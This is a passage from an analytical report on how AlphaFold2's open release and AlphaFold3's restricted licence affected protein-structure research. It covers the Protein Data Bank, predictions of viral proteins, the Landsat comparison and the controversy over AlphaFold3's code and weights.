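As before, "after" is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 earlier. The protein effect controls for fixed differences between proteins, and the year effect controls for anything that changes deposits on all proteins alike. The full model also allows the effects of seven features, such as a protein's length and its number of earlier papers, to change after the release.

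Deposits on a fully covered protein rose by 41% relative to a protein with no coverage (β = 0.342; exp(0.342) ≈ 1.41). For follow-up deposits, which add another structure of a protein solved before 2017, the relative rise was 64% (β = 0.494). Very few proteins have coverage near zero, so the differences between proteins in the top and bottom quarters for coverage are better guides to what happened. These differences are 14% for all deposits and 21% for follow-ups.

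The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise after the release. Before it, the chance that somebody would solve a given unsolved protein in a given year was about 2 in 1,000. Afterward, that chance fell for well-covered proteins relative to uncovered ones, by 31% of the earlier rate. Mohnen and Gans interpret the fall cautiously because they also found one when they ran the same analysis with a pretend release date of 2016, so part of the change was under way before AlphaFold2 existed. Laboratories had probably been running out of easy targets.

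The average also combines positive and negative effects. Mohnen and Gans arranged proteins on a tree by the similarity of their sequences and measured how far each one was from the nearest protein solved before 2017. For unsolved proteins right next to a solved one, high coverage made a first structure more likely. The effect shrank with distance and, on a scale that runs to about 1.8, turned negative at about 1. More than half of the unsolved proteins lie beyond that point.

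The result for follow-up deposits is more robust than the one for all deposits. In the raw data, follow-ups rose most among the best-covered proteins, as the model implies. Total deposits rose most among the worst-covered proteins, and the 41% estimate appears only after the adjustments. Mohnen and Gans attribute the raw pattern in total deposits to the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen copies of a protein with an electron beam. The technique made it easier to study large proteins and proteins embedded in cell membranes, which AlphaFold2 tends to predict less well. Their explanation is plausible, but the 41% estimate is reliable only if they adjusted for the right factors.

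### Why a prediction can encourage one experiment and discourage another

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern with two opposing effects. Knowing a protein's basic shape helps a laboratory find out how a drug attaches to it. AlphaFold2 predicts that shape but does not show the drug in place, so it makes the experiment cheaper without making it redundant. If the laboratory's aim was to find the basic shape itself, the prediction already provides much of the experiment's value.

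The types of follow-up structure fit this account. Structures that show a protein in a new shape, or with another molecule attached, rose by 98% with full coverage. Those that only extend or refine the known shape rose by 23%, which is barely distinguishable from no change. Structures that repeat an earlier result without adding to it had the largest estimated rise, 176%, but that estimate is very uncertain. Some of these may be useful checks on predictions, and others may have been made only because they had become easy to make.

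The response also depends on the experimental method. Cryo-electron microscopy deposits rose by 68% with coverage, while the estimate for X-ray crystallography, 34%, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mohnen and Gans contrast this with *AI in the lab* (2026), a working paper by Qian, who found that X-ray work on proteins predicted with very high confidence fell after the release. Qian compared the very-high-confidence group with the rest, whereas Mohnen and Gans estimated one average slope across all levels of coverage. Both results can be right if good predictions help experimenters but excellent ones leave them with less reason to use X-rays. The fall also fits Qian's finding, mentioned by Hill and Stein, of a shift towards badly predicted proteins within narrow classes.

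### The data that later models will learn from

AlphaFold2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, and later models will be trained on what laboratories add to it, so Mohnen and Gans examine which kinds of structures were added. With full coverage, deposits that show a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, and deposits with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by about 22%. First structures from a family of similar sequences fell by 49%, and new folds fell by 62%. The estimate for new folds is the least precise because they make up only about 1.5% of deposits. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from a fall of 29% to one of 80%.

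Laboratories have little reason to correct this on their own. Suppose that a structure from an unexplored family is worth 10 units to whoever trains the next model, and that the laboratory that solves it receives 2 of them, for example through a grant that rewards useful data. The laboratory ignores the other 8 when it chooses its next project. In the notation of Mohnen and Gans, the missing reward is (1 − θ)τ, where τ is the structure's value to later models and θ is the share that the laboratory captures. If τ is largest for the most remote proteins, the missing reward is also largest for them. AlphaFold2 makes the problem worse by reducing what laboratories gain from solving those proteins' structures.

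The argument is sound, but Mohnen and Gans did not measure τ or θ, or test whether any model became worse. The extra data may be especially useful for training newer models. AlphaFold3, for example, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, so it should benefit more from structures with molecules attached than AlphaFold2 would have. Whether this benefit outweighs the loss of new families depends on how well models can extrapolate from the families already in their training data.

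### New targets across the whole field

Using the same archive, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They examined 245,396 deposited structures and grouped proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical. A target counts as new if its group had no deposited structure a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the share of new targets in the average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend.

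The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well. Papers that cite AlphaFold covered 38% more new sequences than papers that don't. Selection probably explains some of this gap, because crystallographers most need a prediction when no similar protein has been solved. But selection wouldn't explain why the decline stopped across the whole field.

The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the share would have kept falling at the same rate as before 2021. A falling share has to level off eventually, and this one might have begun to do so anyway. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after Covid and that other protein models appeared at about the same time.

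They found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold agreed less well with the experimental data, but the difference vanished when they compared structures of equal resolution, a measure of how sharp the raw data are. Resolution depends mostly on the crystal and the equipment, so the likely explanation is that researchers use AlphaFold2 on harder proteins. This supports a similar observation by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson.

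Sun and colleagues then looked at biologists who use structures but don't solve them. They used an automated system to identify the genes in millions of PubMed abstracts, and a language model to classify which papers had probably used structural information. Among 248,191 such papers, the share about genes without an experimental structure had been falling, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above trend, a relative rise of 22%. A comparison with papers that don't use structures gave a similar 5.2 points. The share about understudied human genes rose by 29% relative to its 2020 level.

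These results agree with Hill and Stein and don't depend on how quickly SwissProt's curators process new papers, but they have a different weakness. Before 2021, a biologist who studied an unsolved protein usually had no structure to use, so the paper would have fallen into the comparison group. Once a prediction existed, the same biologist could add it to the same paper, which would then fall into the structure-using group. The share of structure-using papers that are about unsolved genes would then rise even if nobody had changed what they studied. This is a real possibility because Sun and colleagues report that the growth of the structure-using group came largely from papers that cite AlphaFold.

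They attribute the shift to AlphaFold2 helping most where scientists previously knew least. If, for example, it raised the chance of success from 60% to 66% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 20% for a remote one, the remote project would still be riskier, but more laboratories would consider it because its chances had doubled. Molecular replacement with experimental structures had the opposite effect because it helped most with proteins that had close relatives in the archive. Mohnen and Gans would reply that a better chance of success isn't enough to attract laboratories if the prediction has already removed much of the reward.

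### Which conflicts are real

| Study | What it follows | What it compares with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers on each protein, and deposits across the field | Proteins solved earlier, and deposits before the release | More papers on unsolved proteins, almost unchanged deposits |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers and laboratories | Matched non-users | Users deposit more structures, including first structures |
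| Mohnen and Gans | Deposits on each protein | Proteins with less confident predictions | More follow-up structures, no rise in first structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Projects across the field | The trend before the release | The decline in new targets stopped |

The 41% rise is a difference between proteins, so it is consistent with a flat total. The model's year effects remove any overall change in deposits. If the 41% were a gain over a world without AlphaFold2, a protein with average coverage would have gained about 35% (exp(0.342 × 0.87) ≈ 1.35), and Hill and Stein would very likely have detected a jump that large. However, their data end in March 2024, and Mohnen and Gans's estimates keep growing until 2025, so the total may have risen somewhat since.

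The 45% rise among users is also compatible with a nearly flat total. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If users deposited 20 of every 100 structures, and the model led them to deposit 45% more, they would have deposited about 14 without it, for a total of 94. The total would therefore have risen by only 6% or 7%, even if the model caused the whole difference between users and non-users. Hill and Stein could easily describe a rise of this size as almost no change. Users' true share could be higher, however, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count everything that users deposit after first citing AlphaFold2.

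Research can spread to more proteins while the choice of structures to solve becomes narrower. A good prediction for an obscure protein lets a biologist study what the protein does without waiting for anyone to solve its structure, but it also gives structural biologists less reason to solve it. This fits the findings of Hill and Stein, who found an increase in papers on such proteins, and of Mohnen and Gans, who found no increase in first structures. *folding knowledge*, an undated abstract on Mohnen's website, is more optimistic than the 2026 paper and suggests that AlphaFold2 "may broaden the scientific opportunity frontier". The abstract emphasizes the growth of experiments on well-covered proteins, whereas the paper separates first structures from follow-ups.

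The disagreement over new structures is harder to resolve. It stems partly from definitions. Sun and colleagues group proteins at 70% sequence identity, so they can count a protein that is 60% identical to a solved one as new. Mohnen and Gans group them at 50%, so they would usually place that protein in a family that already has a structure. They too find more first structures among such close relatives of solved proteins.

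The comparison groups also matter. Mohnen and Gans report that new folds fell by 62% among well-predicted proteins relative to badly predicted ones. Both studies' findings could be accurate if AlphaFold2's users found many of their new folds among badly predicted proteins, perhaps with the help of a partial prediction. The users would then look more adventurous in Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, while Mohnen and Gans would measure a relative decline in new folds among well-predicted proteins.

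These explanations don't fully account for the disagreement. Sun and colleagues find that the turn towards new targets is strongest among well-predicted proteins, while Mohnen and Gans find no rise in first structures for these proteins. The first study measures new targets as a share of projects, against a falling trend, and the second measures the yearly chance that a protein's structure is solved, but this difference may not be enough to explain the conflicting results. Applying both measures to the same proteins would help settle the question. For now, the evidence for more work on familiar proteins is stronger than the evidence about unexplored ones.

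### Free access to the predictions

Like Hill and Stein's work, these studies measure the effect of the tool, not of its openness. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson speculate that free access to the model and its predictions made it cheaper and less risky to explore unfamiliar proteins. Their data could support a better test. They sorted the other advances by method, but sorting them by release terms could show whether freely available methods spread further than restricted ones of similar quality. Selection would still be a problem, because developers choose the release terms.

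The results on who did the extra experiments offer some indirect evidence about the effect of free access. Mohnen and Gans found that more laboratories deposited structures of well-covered proteins after the release, as one would expect if free access lets newcomers in. But follow-ups by laboratories that had already worked on a protein rose by 138%, compared with 58% for laboratories new to it. Established groups with a project in progress would also have been the most likely to pay for a subscription, so much of the rise in follow-up structures might have happened under paid access too.

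Companies also responded, and a non-commercial licence could have deterred them. With full coverage, their follow-up deposits rose by 248%, compared with 72% for academic laboratories, although the difference is only weakly significant. Because companies started from a very low base, they contributed only about a quarter as many extra structures as academic laboratories did. These figures exclude structures that companies did not publish.

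Mohnen and Gans suggest that public consortia, grants, prizes or data contracts could pay for experiments to determine protein structures from unexplored families. A company that trains its own models could also fund these experiments, and it would have more reason to do so if it kept the results private, because it would capture more of the benefit. Other developers would then not have the data to train their models.

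## Public databases before and after AlphaFold2

Structural biologists shared experimental structures through the Protein Data Bank long before DeepMind made AlphaFold2's predictions freely available. The archive is itself an open release that had a large effect on later research, including AlphaFold2.

### Fifty years of deposits

A group of structural scientists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, describe it as the first open-access digital archive in biology. Deposits were voluntary at first, and by the 1980s structural biologists worried that valuable data would be lost. The biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned to make deposit a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually required deposit. Since 2008 crystallographers have also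 had to submit their X-ray measurements, so the archive's staff can check each structure against them.

The journals required laboratories to release a structure to get credit for discovering it. Without this rule, a laboratory that had solved a structure would have had a good reason to keep it private and write several more papers before its rivals could use it.

The Protein Data Bank held 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025, although many of them are of proteins already in the archive. It distributed 14 magnetic tapes of 77 structures each in 1977, and users downloaded more than 3.1 billion files in 2023. Structural biologists now probably make up less than 1% of users. The licence sets no conditions, so companies may use the data as freely as universities.

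### What the archive is worth

Berman and Burley, who have both helped run the archive, estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures it held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, or about $98,000 each. That figure seems to be a rounded assumption rather than a measurement. In a workshop presentation, Berman gave a range of $50,000 to more than $250,000 per structure and used $100,000 to calculate the total. Using the full range, the replacement cost could be anywhere from $11 billion to more than $53 billion. Hill and Stein's figure of $100,000 isn't an independent check, because it comes from a 2017 Rutgers University report on the archive.

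Sharing the structures costs very little by comparison. In 2023 the archive's US centre spent about $420 checking and processing each new structure, and about $10 preserving each existing one. If a structure cost $100,000 to determine, sharing it therefore adds less than half a percent to its cost.

Replacement cost measures what scientists spent and leaves out the benefits of using the data. The Rutgers analysts tried to value those benefits by looking at how the public sector used the data on the US centre's website in 2017. Their estimate was about $9.2 billion, more than 1,500 times the centre's federal funding at the time. It is too low in one respect, because it excludes the benefits from drug and biotechnology companies. But the analysts were not independent of the centre, which Rutgers helps run, and they estimated the value of using the data rather than the value of free access.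 If the archive had charged a subscription, many laboratories would have paid, and the loss would have been whatever research the others gave up.

The archive held structures for about 88% of the targets of 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. This doesn't show that the drugs' developers relied on public data, because drug companies also solve structures themselves and sometimes deposit them after they have found the drug.

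### From deposited structures to AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 is the clearest example of research that depended on the archive. DeepMind trained the model on proteins from the archive by repeatedly comparing the structure it predicted from a protein's sequence with the experimental structure, then adjusting the weights to reduce the difference.

Public sequence databases supplied the related sequences that AlphaFold2 needs as input. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, name two such resources behind modern structure predictors: UniProt, the main catalogue of protein sequences, and MGnify, which collects sequences from microbial communities. AlphaFold2's training data also included structures predicted from a starting set of about 350,000 sequences of proteins without a known structure.

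DeepMind could hardly have produced this data itself. At $100,000 a structure, even a tenth of the archive would have cost about $2 billion, and the experiments would have taken years. All three winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, including Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, acknowledged the archive's role.

The archive's terms allowed DeepMind to train on public structures and keep the model secret, and they allow any other company to do the same. Open data made AlphaFold2 possible, but sharing the model was a separate decision by DeepMind.

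### The AlphaFold Database

DeepMind runs the AlphaFold Database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which is part of a publicly funded European laboratory. The licence on the predictions lets anyone adapt them, redistribute them and use them commercially if they credit the source.

The AlphaFold Database reached 214 million structures by 2023 but then fell several years behind UniProt, so it lacked many newly described proteins. The hosts brought it up to date in November 2025. They have since accepted predictions from other groups, including more than 17 million for bacterial proteins, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports the addition of predictions that show how proteins fit together. By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*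 offered more than 260 million predictions.

Bertoni and colleagues count about 4.5 million users of the website and more than 18,000 downloads of archives that cover an organism's whole set of proteins. Web statistics often count someone who uses two devices as two people, and they miss people who see the predictions elsewhere, such as on UniProt's pages.

Varadi and colleagues argue that publishing AlphaFold2's predictions is useful even though anyone can download the model, because many biologists are unfamiliar with scientific software, and because looking up a structure takes seconds while predicting it can take hours. For example, only about 4% of the proteins of thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, have an experimental structure. A biologist who finds that one of the plant's genes affects flowering can look up the protein, see which parts of the prediction are reliable, and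 get a list of proteins with similar shapes. If one of those has a known function, it can suggest a hypothesis to test.

Downloading predicted structures saves more time for people who study large numbers of proteins. At a minute per protein, one graphics processor would need about 400 years to predict 214 million structures, not counting the time to search for related sequences. A university computing centre with a fast connection can download them all in about two and a half days.

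A shared database also spreads mistakes. A numerical bug in the July 2022 release lowered the accuracy of about 4% of the predictions (some 8 million structures), and the hosts did not correct them until November. The faulty predictions had low confidence scores, so careful users had some warning.

### Papers that cite the database

Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025), in *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, tried to separate the database's influence from the model's. They collected papers published up to August 2024 and compared 13,049 that cite the main AlphaFold2 paper but not the database paper with 659 that cite only the database paper.

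Romasanta and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the papers' titles, abstracts and keywords into ten topics. Papers citing the database focused more on drug discovery, disease mechanisms and large molecular complexes, while those citing the model focused more on machine learning and protein prediction. They interpret this as a sign that accessible data helps knowledge spread into applied research. A simpler explanation is that computer scientists who develop rival algorithms cite the paper that describes the algorithm. The difference would then exist even if the database had not changed what any biologist studied.

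For their other comparisons, they paired each of the 659 papers with one that cites only the model, from the same year and the same journal or field.

| Average per paper | Cites only the database | Cites only the model | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.7 | 8.0 | No |
| Organisations | 4.9 | 5.6 | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Citations received | 7.0 | 4.5 | No |

Romasanta and colleagues tentatively suggest that ready-made predictions reduce the need for partners with computing expertise. That is plausible, but a p-value of 0.032 is weak evidence when the study also tested ten topics and several other outcomes. They also note that Masaryk University in Brno, not one of the usual top research institutions, produced the most papers that cite only the database, but its 45 papers could easily come from one or two prolific groups.

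The sample is an even bigger problem, because the main comparison leaves out the 80% of the 3,310 papers citing the database that also cite the model. The excluded papers probably represent more typical users, since the database's hosts long asked people to cite both papers. Romasanta and colleagues call their work exploratory and acknowledge that the matching ignores differences such as funding and seniority. Because the model and the database were both free, the study compares two forms of open release.

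### Viral proteins

Viral proteins offer a more interesting comparison, because for years biologists could download the model but the database had no predictions for these proteins. DeepMind left them out in 2021, apparently for safety reasons, though Varadi and colleagues list the exclusion without explaining it. DeepMind was thinking about such risks at the time. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) write that the company began in 2020 to examine how its research might affect biosecurity, and that it consulted more than 50 experts over the course of AlphaFold's development.

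The gap was a loss for virologists because protein structures can reveal family relationships that sequences hide. Viruses mutate so fast that related proteins often no longer have recognisably similar sequences, but their shapes change much more slowly. The Protein Data Bank was a poor substitute. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses* (Lytras, Ghafari and Grove, 2026) reports that about a quarter of its viral structures come from two viruses, HIV-1 and the virus that causes Covid-19.

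Because DeepMind had released the weights, virologists could fill the gap. Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues (2024), in *BFVD*, ran AlphaFold2 on 351,242 viral sequences, chosen to represent more than three million. The predictions took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for a year, or about 90 seconds per structure. For sequences with few known relatives, they searched a large public collection of genetic data for more relatives and repeated the predictions, which improved about 36% of the structures. Of the final structures, 62% had no close match in the Protein Data Bank or the AlphaFold Database.

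Lytras and colleagues count eight large collections of predicted viral structures, with about 4.4 million structures in total, which they say the community produced within about a year. The AlphaFold Database now includes several of them. It added Viro3D, a collection of more than 85,000 structures from human and animal viruses, in February 2026, according to Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*.

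In September 2026 the database opened a Pandemic Preparedness portal, which gathers all its viral predictions. The new material covers 2,812 viruses or strains from 23 families that matter for human health. It includes 5,279 high-confidence pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones. DeepMind helped produce these pairs. The portal also includes 4,681 pairs of identical proteins from the Viral AlphaFold Database, which Odai, Leemann and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Viral AlphaFold Database of monomers and homodimers reveals conserved protein folds*.

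If DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public database for safety, doing so could only delay access, because anyone with modest computing power could predict the structures with the released weights. A developer who wants to withhold dangerous predictions has to restrict the model as well. By 2024 DeepMind was judging risk partly by what was already available elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues point out that the Protein Data Bank contains openly available structures from viruses and other pathogens.

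The first large collections of predicted viral protein structures did not appear until around 2024, three years after the AlphaFold Database opened. Researchers could use this gap to estimate how much ready-made predictions help research beyond what the open model alone does, by comparing work on viral proteins with work on similar proteins that the database covered. Covid-19 distorted virus research in those years, so viruses that infect plants or bacteria would probably make a better test than those that infect humans.

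### Cheaper satellite images

AlphaFold2 and its database never switched from paid to free access, but some other scientific data has become cheaper and easier to share. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 to photograph the Earth's surface. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and did not let buyers share them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images for free.

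Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 Landsat papers from 1975 to 2005. The number of papers per year barely grew in the commercial period and rose quickly after 1995. Other changes in the 1990s could also explain the rise, so they divided the Earth into blocks of about 115 by 115 miles, the size of one image, and compared blocks with above-average coverage in 1985 with the rest. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer usable images, and easier access should have helped research most where there were many good images to buy.

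Papers on the well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to other blocks. Highly cited papers rose about sixfold, but they were so rare that the exact figure means little. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about 50%, which suggests that much of the extra research was on places scientists were already studying.

Nagaraj and colleagues tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out China, where science was growing fast, and when they compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in Earth and environmental science. New images after 1995 did not explain it. Cheaper computers are harder to rule out, because they made image analysis easier in the same years and would have helped most where there were many images to analyse. But publications also jumped after later changes in access in 1999 and 2001, and cheaper computers are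 less likely to have caused a jump each time.

The growth came mainly from universities outside the world's top 50 and from low- and middle-income countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one previous user. Newcomers wrote more papers, which explains some of the difference, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Newcomers often worked close to home. For example, one Chinese project used Landsat to study the spread of disease by freshwater snails in Sichuan. These comparisons describe who published after 1995. Unlike the comparison between blocks, they don't establish that better access was the cause.

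The Landsat study is better evidence about access than any of the AlphaFold2 studies, because the terms of access changed while the images stayed the same. It doesn't show the effect of making data free, because six images still cost $15,000 after 1995, down from $26,400, unless a colleague already had them. The right to share images may have mattered more than the 43% price cut, but both changes happened at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

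Newcomers also mattered more for Landsat than for experimental work after AlphaFold2, where Mohnen and Gans found the larger response among laboratories that already worked on a protein. This is probably because free data helps newcomers most when data is the main thing they lack. A geographer with the images has most of what a study needs, while a biologist with a predicted structure still needs a laboratory to determine the structure experimentally.

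### Structures that companies keep

The journals' deposit rule applies only to scientists who publish. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold at least 100,000 unpublished crystal structures of proteins with possible drug molecules attached, equal to more than 40% of the public archive. Companies also keep copies of the archive on their own servers and use it alongside their private structures, so they benefit from other people's deposits without having to make their own.

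Companies treat these structures as trade secrets because a competitor can learn from each one which protein a company is targeting and which molecules bind to it. Berman and Burley argue that many of the structures no longer have commercial value, for example because the project has ended, and that donating them would speed up drug discovery for everyone. Processing 100,000 structures would cost the archive about $42 million, at $420 each. But each company would have to pay staff and lawyers to decide which structures are safe to release, and most of the benefit would go to others.

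The private structures would be especially useful for training models that predict how drugs bind to proteins, because the Protein Data Bank has relatively few examples of the molecules that drug chemists actually work with. Federated training lets companies contribute to such a model without showing anyone their structures. A coordinator sends each company a copy of the model. The company trains it on its own computers and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator combines these, often in proportion to the amount of data each company used, and sends out the updated model for another round:

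new weight = old weight + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

n₁ is the number of structures the first company used, and Δ₁ is the change its training made to the weight. Suppose the first company has 3,000 structures and its training raises the weight by 0.04, while a second company has 1,000 structures and its training lowers the same weight by 0.02. The shared model's weight then rises by (3,000 × 0.04 − 1,000 × 0.02) / 4,000 = 0.025.

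In 2025 a group of drug companies that included AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began to train OpenFold3, an openly released alternative to AlphaFold3, by sharing changes to the model's weights instead of their data. This reduces the risk of disclosure but doesn't remove it, because an expert can sometimes work out details of the training data from the changes. Projects can guard against this by encrypting the changes or adding random noise to them, although too much noise makes the model less accurate.

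Federated training helps the companies more than the public. Any biologist could use a donated structure, and it could help train any future model, while a structure used in federated training improves only the model being trained. The companies can also keep the final weights private, and outsiders would then get neither the structures nor the better model.

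## AlphaFold3: restricted access and the models built to replace it

DeepMind released AlphaFold3 on much tighter terms than AlphaFold2, and several other groups responded by building their own versions. Comparing the two releases gives some idea of how restrictions affect later research, although the models also differ in what they predict and how much competition they faced.

AlphaFold3, which DeepMind developed with Isomorphic Labs, can model proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them over many steps until they form a plausible structure. VentureBeat (2024) notes that it needs no special handling for each kind of molecule because it works directly with atomic coordinates. Most medicines are small molecules that bind to a protein, so AlphaFold3 was potentially more useful to drug companies than its predecessor. This also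 gave Isomorphic Labs more to lose if DeepMind released the model openly.

### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code or weights. The paper included pseudocode, which describes an algorithm's steps to human readers but cannot be run on a computer. Outsiders could use the model only through a free website, AlphaFold Server.

The website allowed each user 10 jobs a day at first and later 20, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. That was enough for a biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but Andrea Pauli's group, which found its fertilisation protein by running an earlier model on about 5,600 pairs, would have needed 280 days at 20 jobs a day. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* pointed out that a dozen students with accounts could run 7,000 jobs a month, which would cut the search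 to less than four weeks. More accounts would not have let anyone try out a new drug candidate, because users had to pick small molecules from a fixed list. The terms also barred commercial use.

On 14 May ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest, and by the end of the month more than 1,000 people had signed it. They objected that nobody could test whether the model works on new drug-like molecules, which was one of the paper's central claims. They expected it to take months to turn the pseudocode into working code, and doubted whether anyone could fully check the result against the original.

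One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had asked for the code several times without getting it, and had told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. The journal then published a revised version without giving him a chance to review it.

Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of *Nature*, replied that the journal accepts some papers without open code and that editors weigh many factors, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". The journal added in an editorial that private companies fund most of the world's research but publish little of it in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should encourage them to submit. Critics saw a double standard, since *Nature* expects academics to provide their code. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, accepted that companies may keep their products secret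 but called the AlphaFold3 paper "at best a white paper".

The editorial was partly right, because without a paper there would have been no pseudocode, and other groups relied on the published method when they rebuilt the model. But this doesn't explain why Dunbrack could not have tested the code confidentially, which would have done DeepMind very little harm.

DeepMind partly conceded within weeks, when Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced that they were working to release AlphaFold3, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

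### Drug discovery and reproducibility

DeepMind acknowledged its commercial motive. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes Kohli as saying that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs had already announced collaborations with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. The IPKat, a patent law blog, interpreted DeepMind's terms as protecting such deals, because the two companies probably would not have paid for a tool that their rivals could download for free.

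This is a reasonable argument for barring commercial use but a weaker one for keeping the weights from universities, unless DeepMind expected the weights to leak. The company evidently came to agree, since it later gave academics the weights but still barred commercial use.

The critics based their case largely on what had happened with AlphaFold2. Dunbrack pointed out that outsiders had used its code to build easier-to-use servers, run predictions in bulk and adapt the method to particular kinds of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who leads the OpenFold project, stressed the importance of finding out when and why the model fails. In an experiment that could not be run through a website, his group had retrained its copy of AlphaFold2 on proteins made only of helices (coiled stretches of the chain) and found that the model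 could still predict the rough geometry of sheets, another common arrangement.

Access to structures may matter less to drug discovery than either side implied. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote at the time that better structures do not solve other crucial problems, such as toxicity, which fits Hill's later point about bottlenecks. If they are right, the restrictions harmed patients less than the critics feared, and an open release would also have hurt Isomorphic Labs less than the company feared.

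### The biosecurity argument

Skipper's reply suggested that the code might have been too dangerous to publish, but DeepMind did not give this as its reason. Johnson found only a statement that the company had consulted experts. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk.

There is still a serious argument for restricting a model like AlphaFold3, because someone could use it to study how a toxin binds to its target or how a virus attaches to human cells. Developers who run the model on their own website can see what users submit, refuse some requests and shut the service down, but nobody can recall released weights once they have spread.

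DeepMind's terms fit a commercial motive much better than a safety one. They exclude companies regardless of what they work on, so a vaccine manufacturer cannot get the weights, while a university laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can apply. The first page of the request form covers the applicant's name, country and organisation, but not the planned research. DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each copy of the weights, which would help it trace a leak, but that would protect its business as well as the public.

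In 2023, DeepMind published the code of AlphaMissense, which predicts whether small genetic changes cause disease, but withheld part of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argues that if safety had been the concern with AlphaFold3, DeepMind should have said so and released the code in the same way. By the end of 2024, anyone could download similar models from other developers. Biosecurity explains little about the restrictions on AlphaFold3, though it may be a good reason to restrict some future model.

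### What the licence forbids

DeepMind released AlphaFold3's code on 11 November 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Anyone could download it for non-commercial use. The weights were available only on request to scientists with an academic affiliation, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

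The main conditions appear in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the form for requesting the weights:

| Subject | What the terms allow | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Universities, non-profits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies | Companies, and anyone acting for one |
| Commercial work | None | Any use of the weights or predictions in connection with commercial activities |
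| Training other models | Not listed among the forbidden uses if the model does something different | Using predictions to train a structure predictor similar to AlphaFold3 |
| Sharing the weights | Within the user's own organisation | Publishing them or passing them to anyone else |
| Sharing predictions | Publishing and adapting them, with a notice of any changes | Passing them on free of DeepMind's conditions |

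Access is free but at Google's sole discretion, and applicants can expect an answer in two or three working days.

The terms bar companies from using the weights and also from using predictions that others make with them. If a university biologist predicts how a molecule blocks a bacterial enzyme and publishes the structure, a drug company may read the paper but may not use the prediction in its own programme. It could use AlphaFold2's published predictions in this way. The line between academic and commercial use is also awkward for academics, who often take industry money or start companies. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, recommends legal advice for anyone whose project has or may have commercial interests. The university installs the software but requires each user to request the weights, to make sure that users understand the legal limits.

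The OpenFold team used DeepMind's AlphaFold2 weights to generate some of its training data. The ban on training similar models kept developers who wanted to copy AlphaFold3 from using its predictions in the same way, though they were still free to use AlphaFold2's.

DeepMind later changed the code to a permissive licence, so a company can now build it into a product, but the company must train its own weights to make the product work. DeepMind has since used similarly restrictive terms for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* bar commercial activities and most training of other machine learning models, whatever their purpose.

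### The relicensing of AlphaFold2

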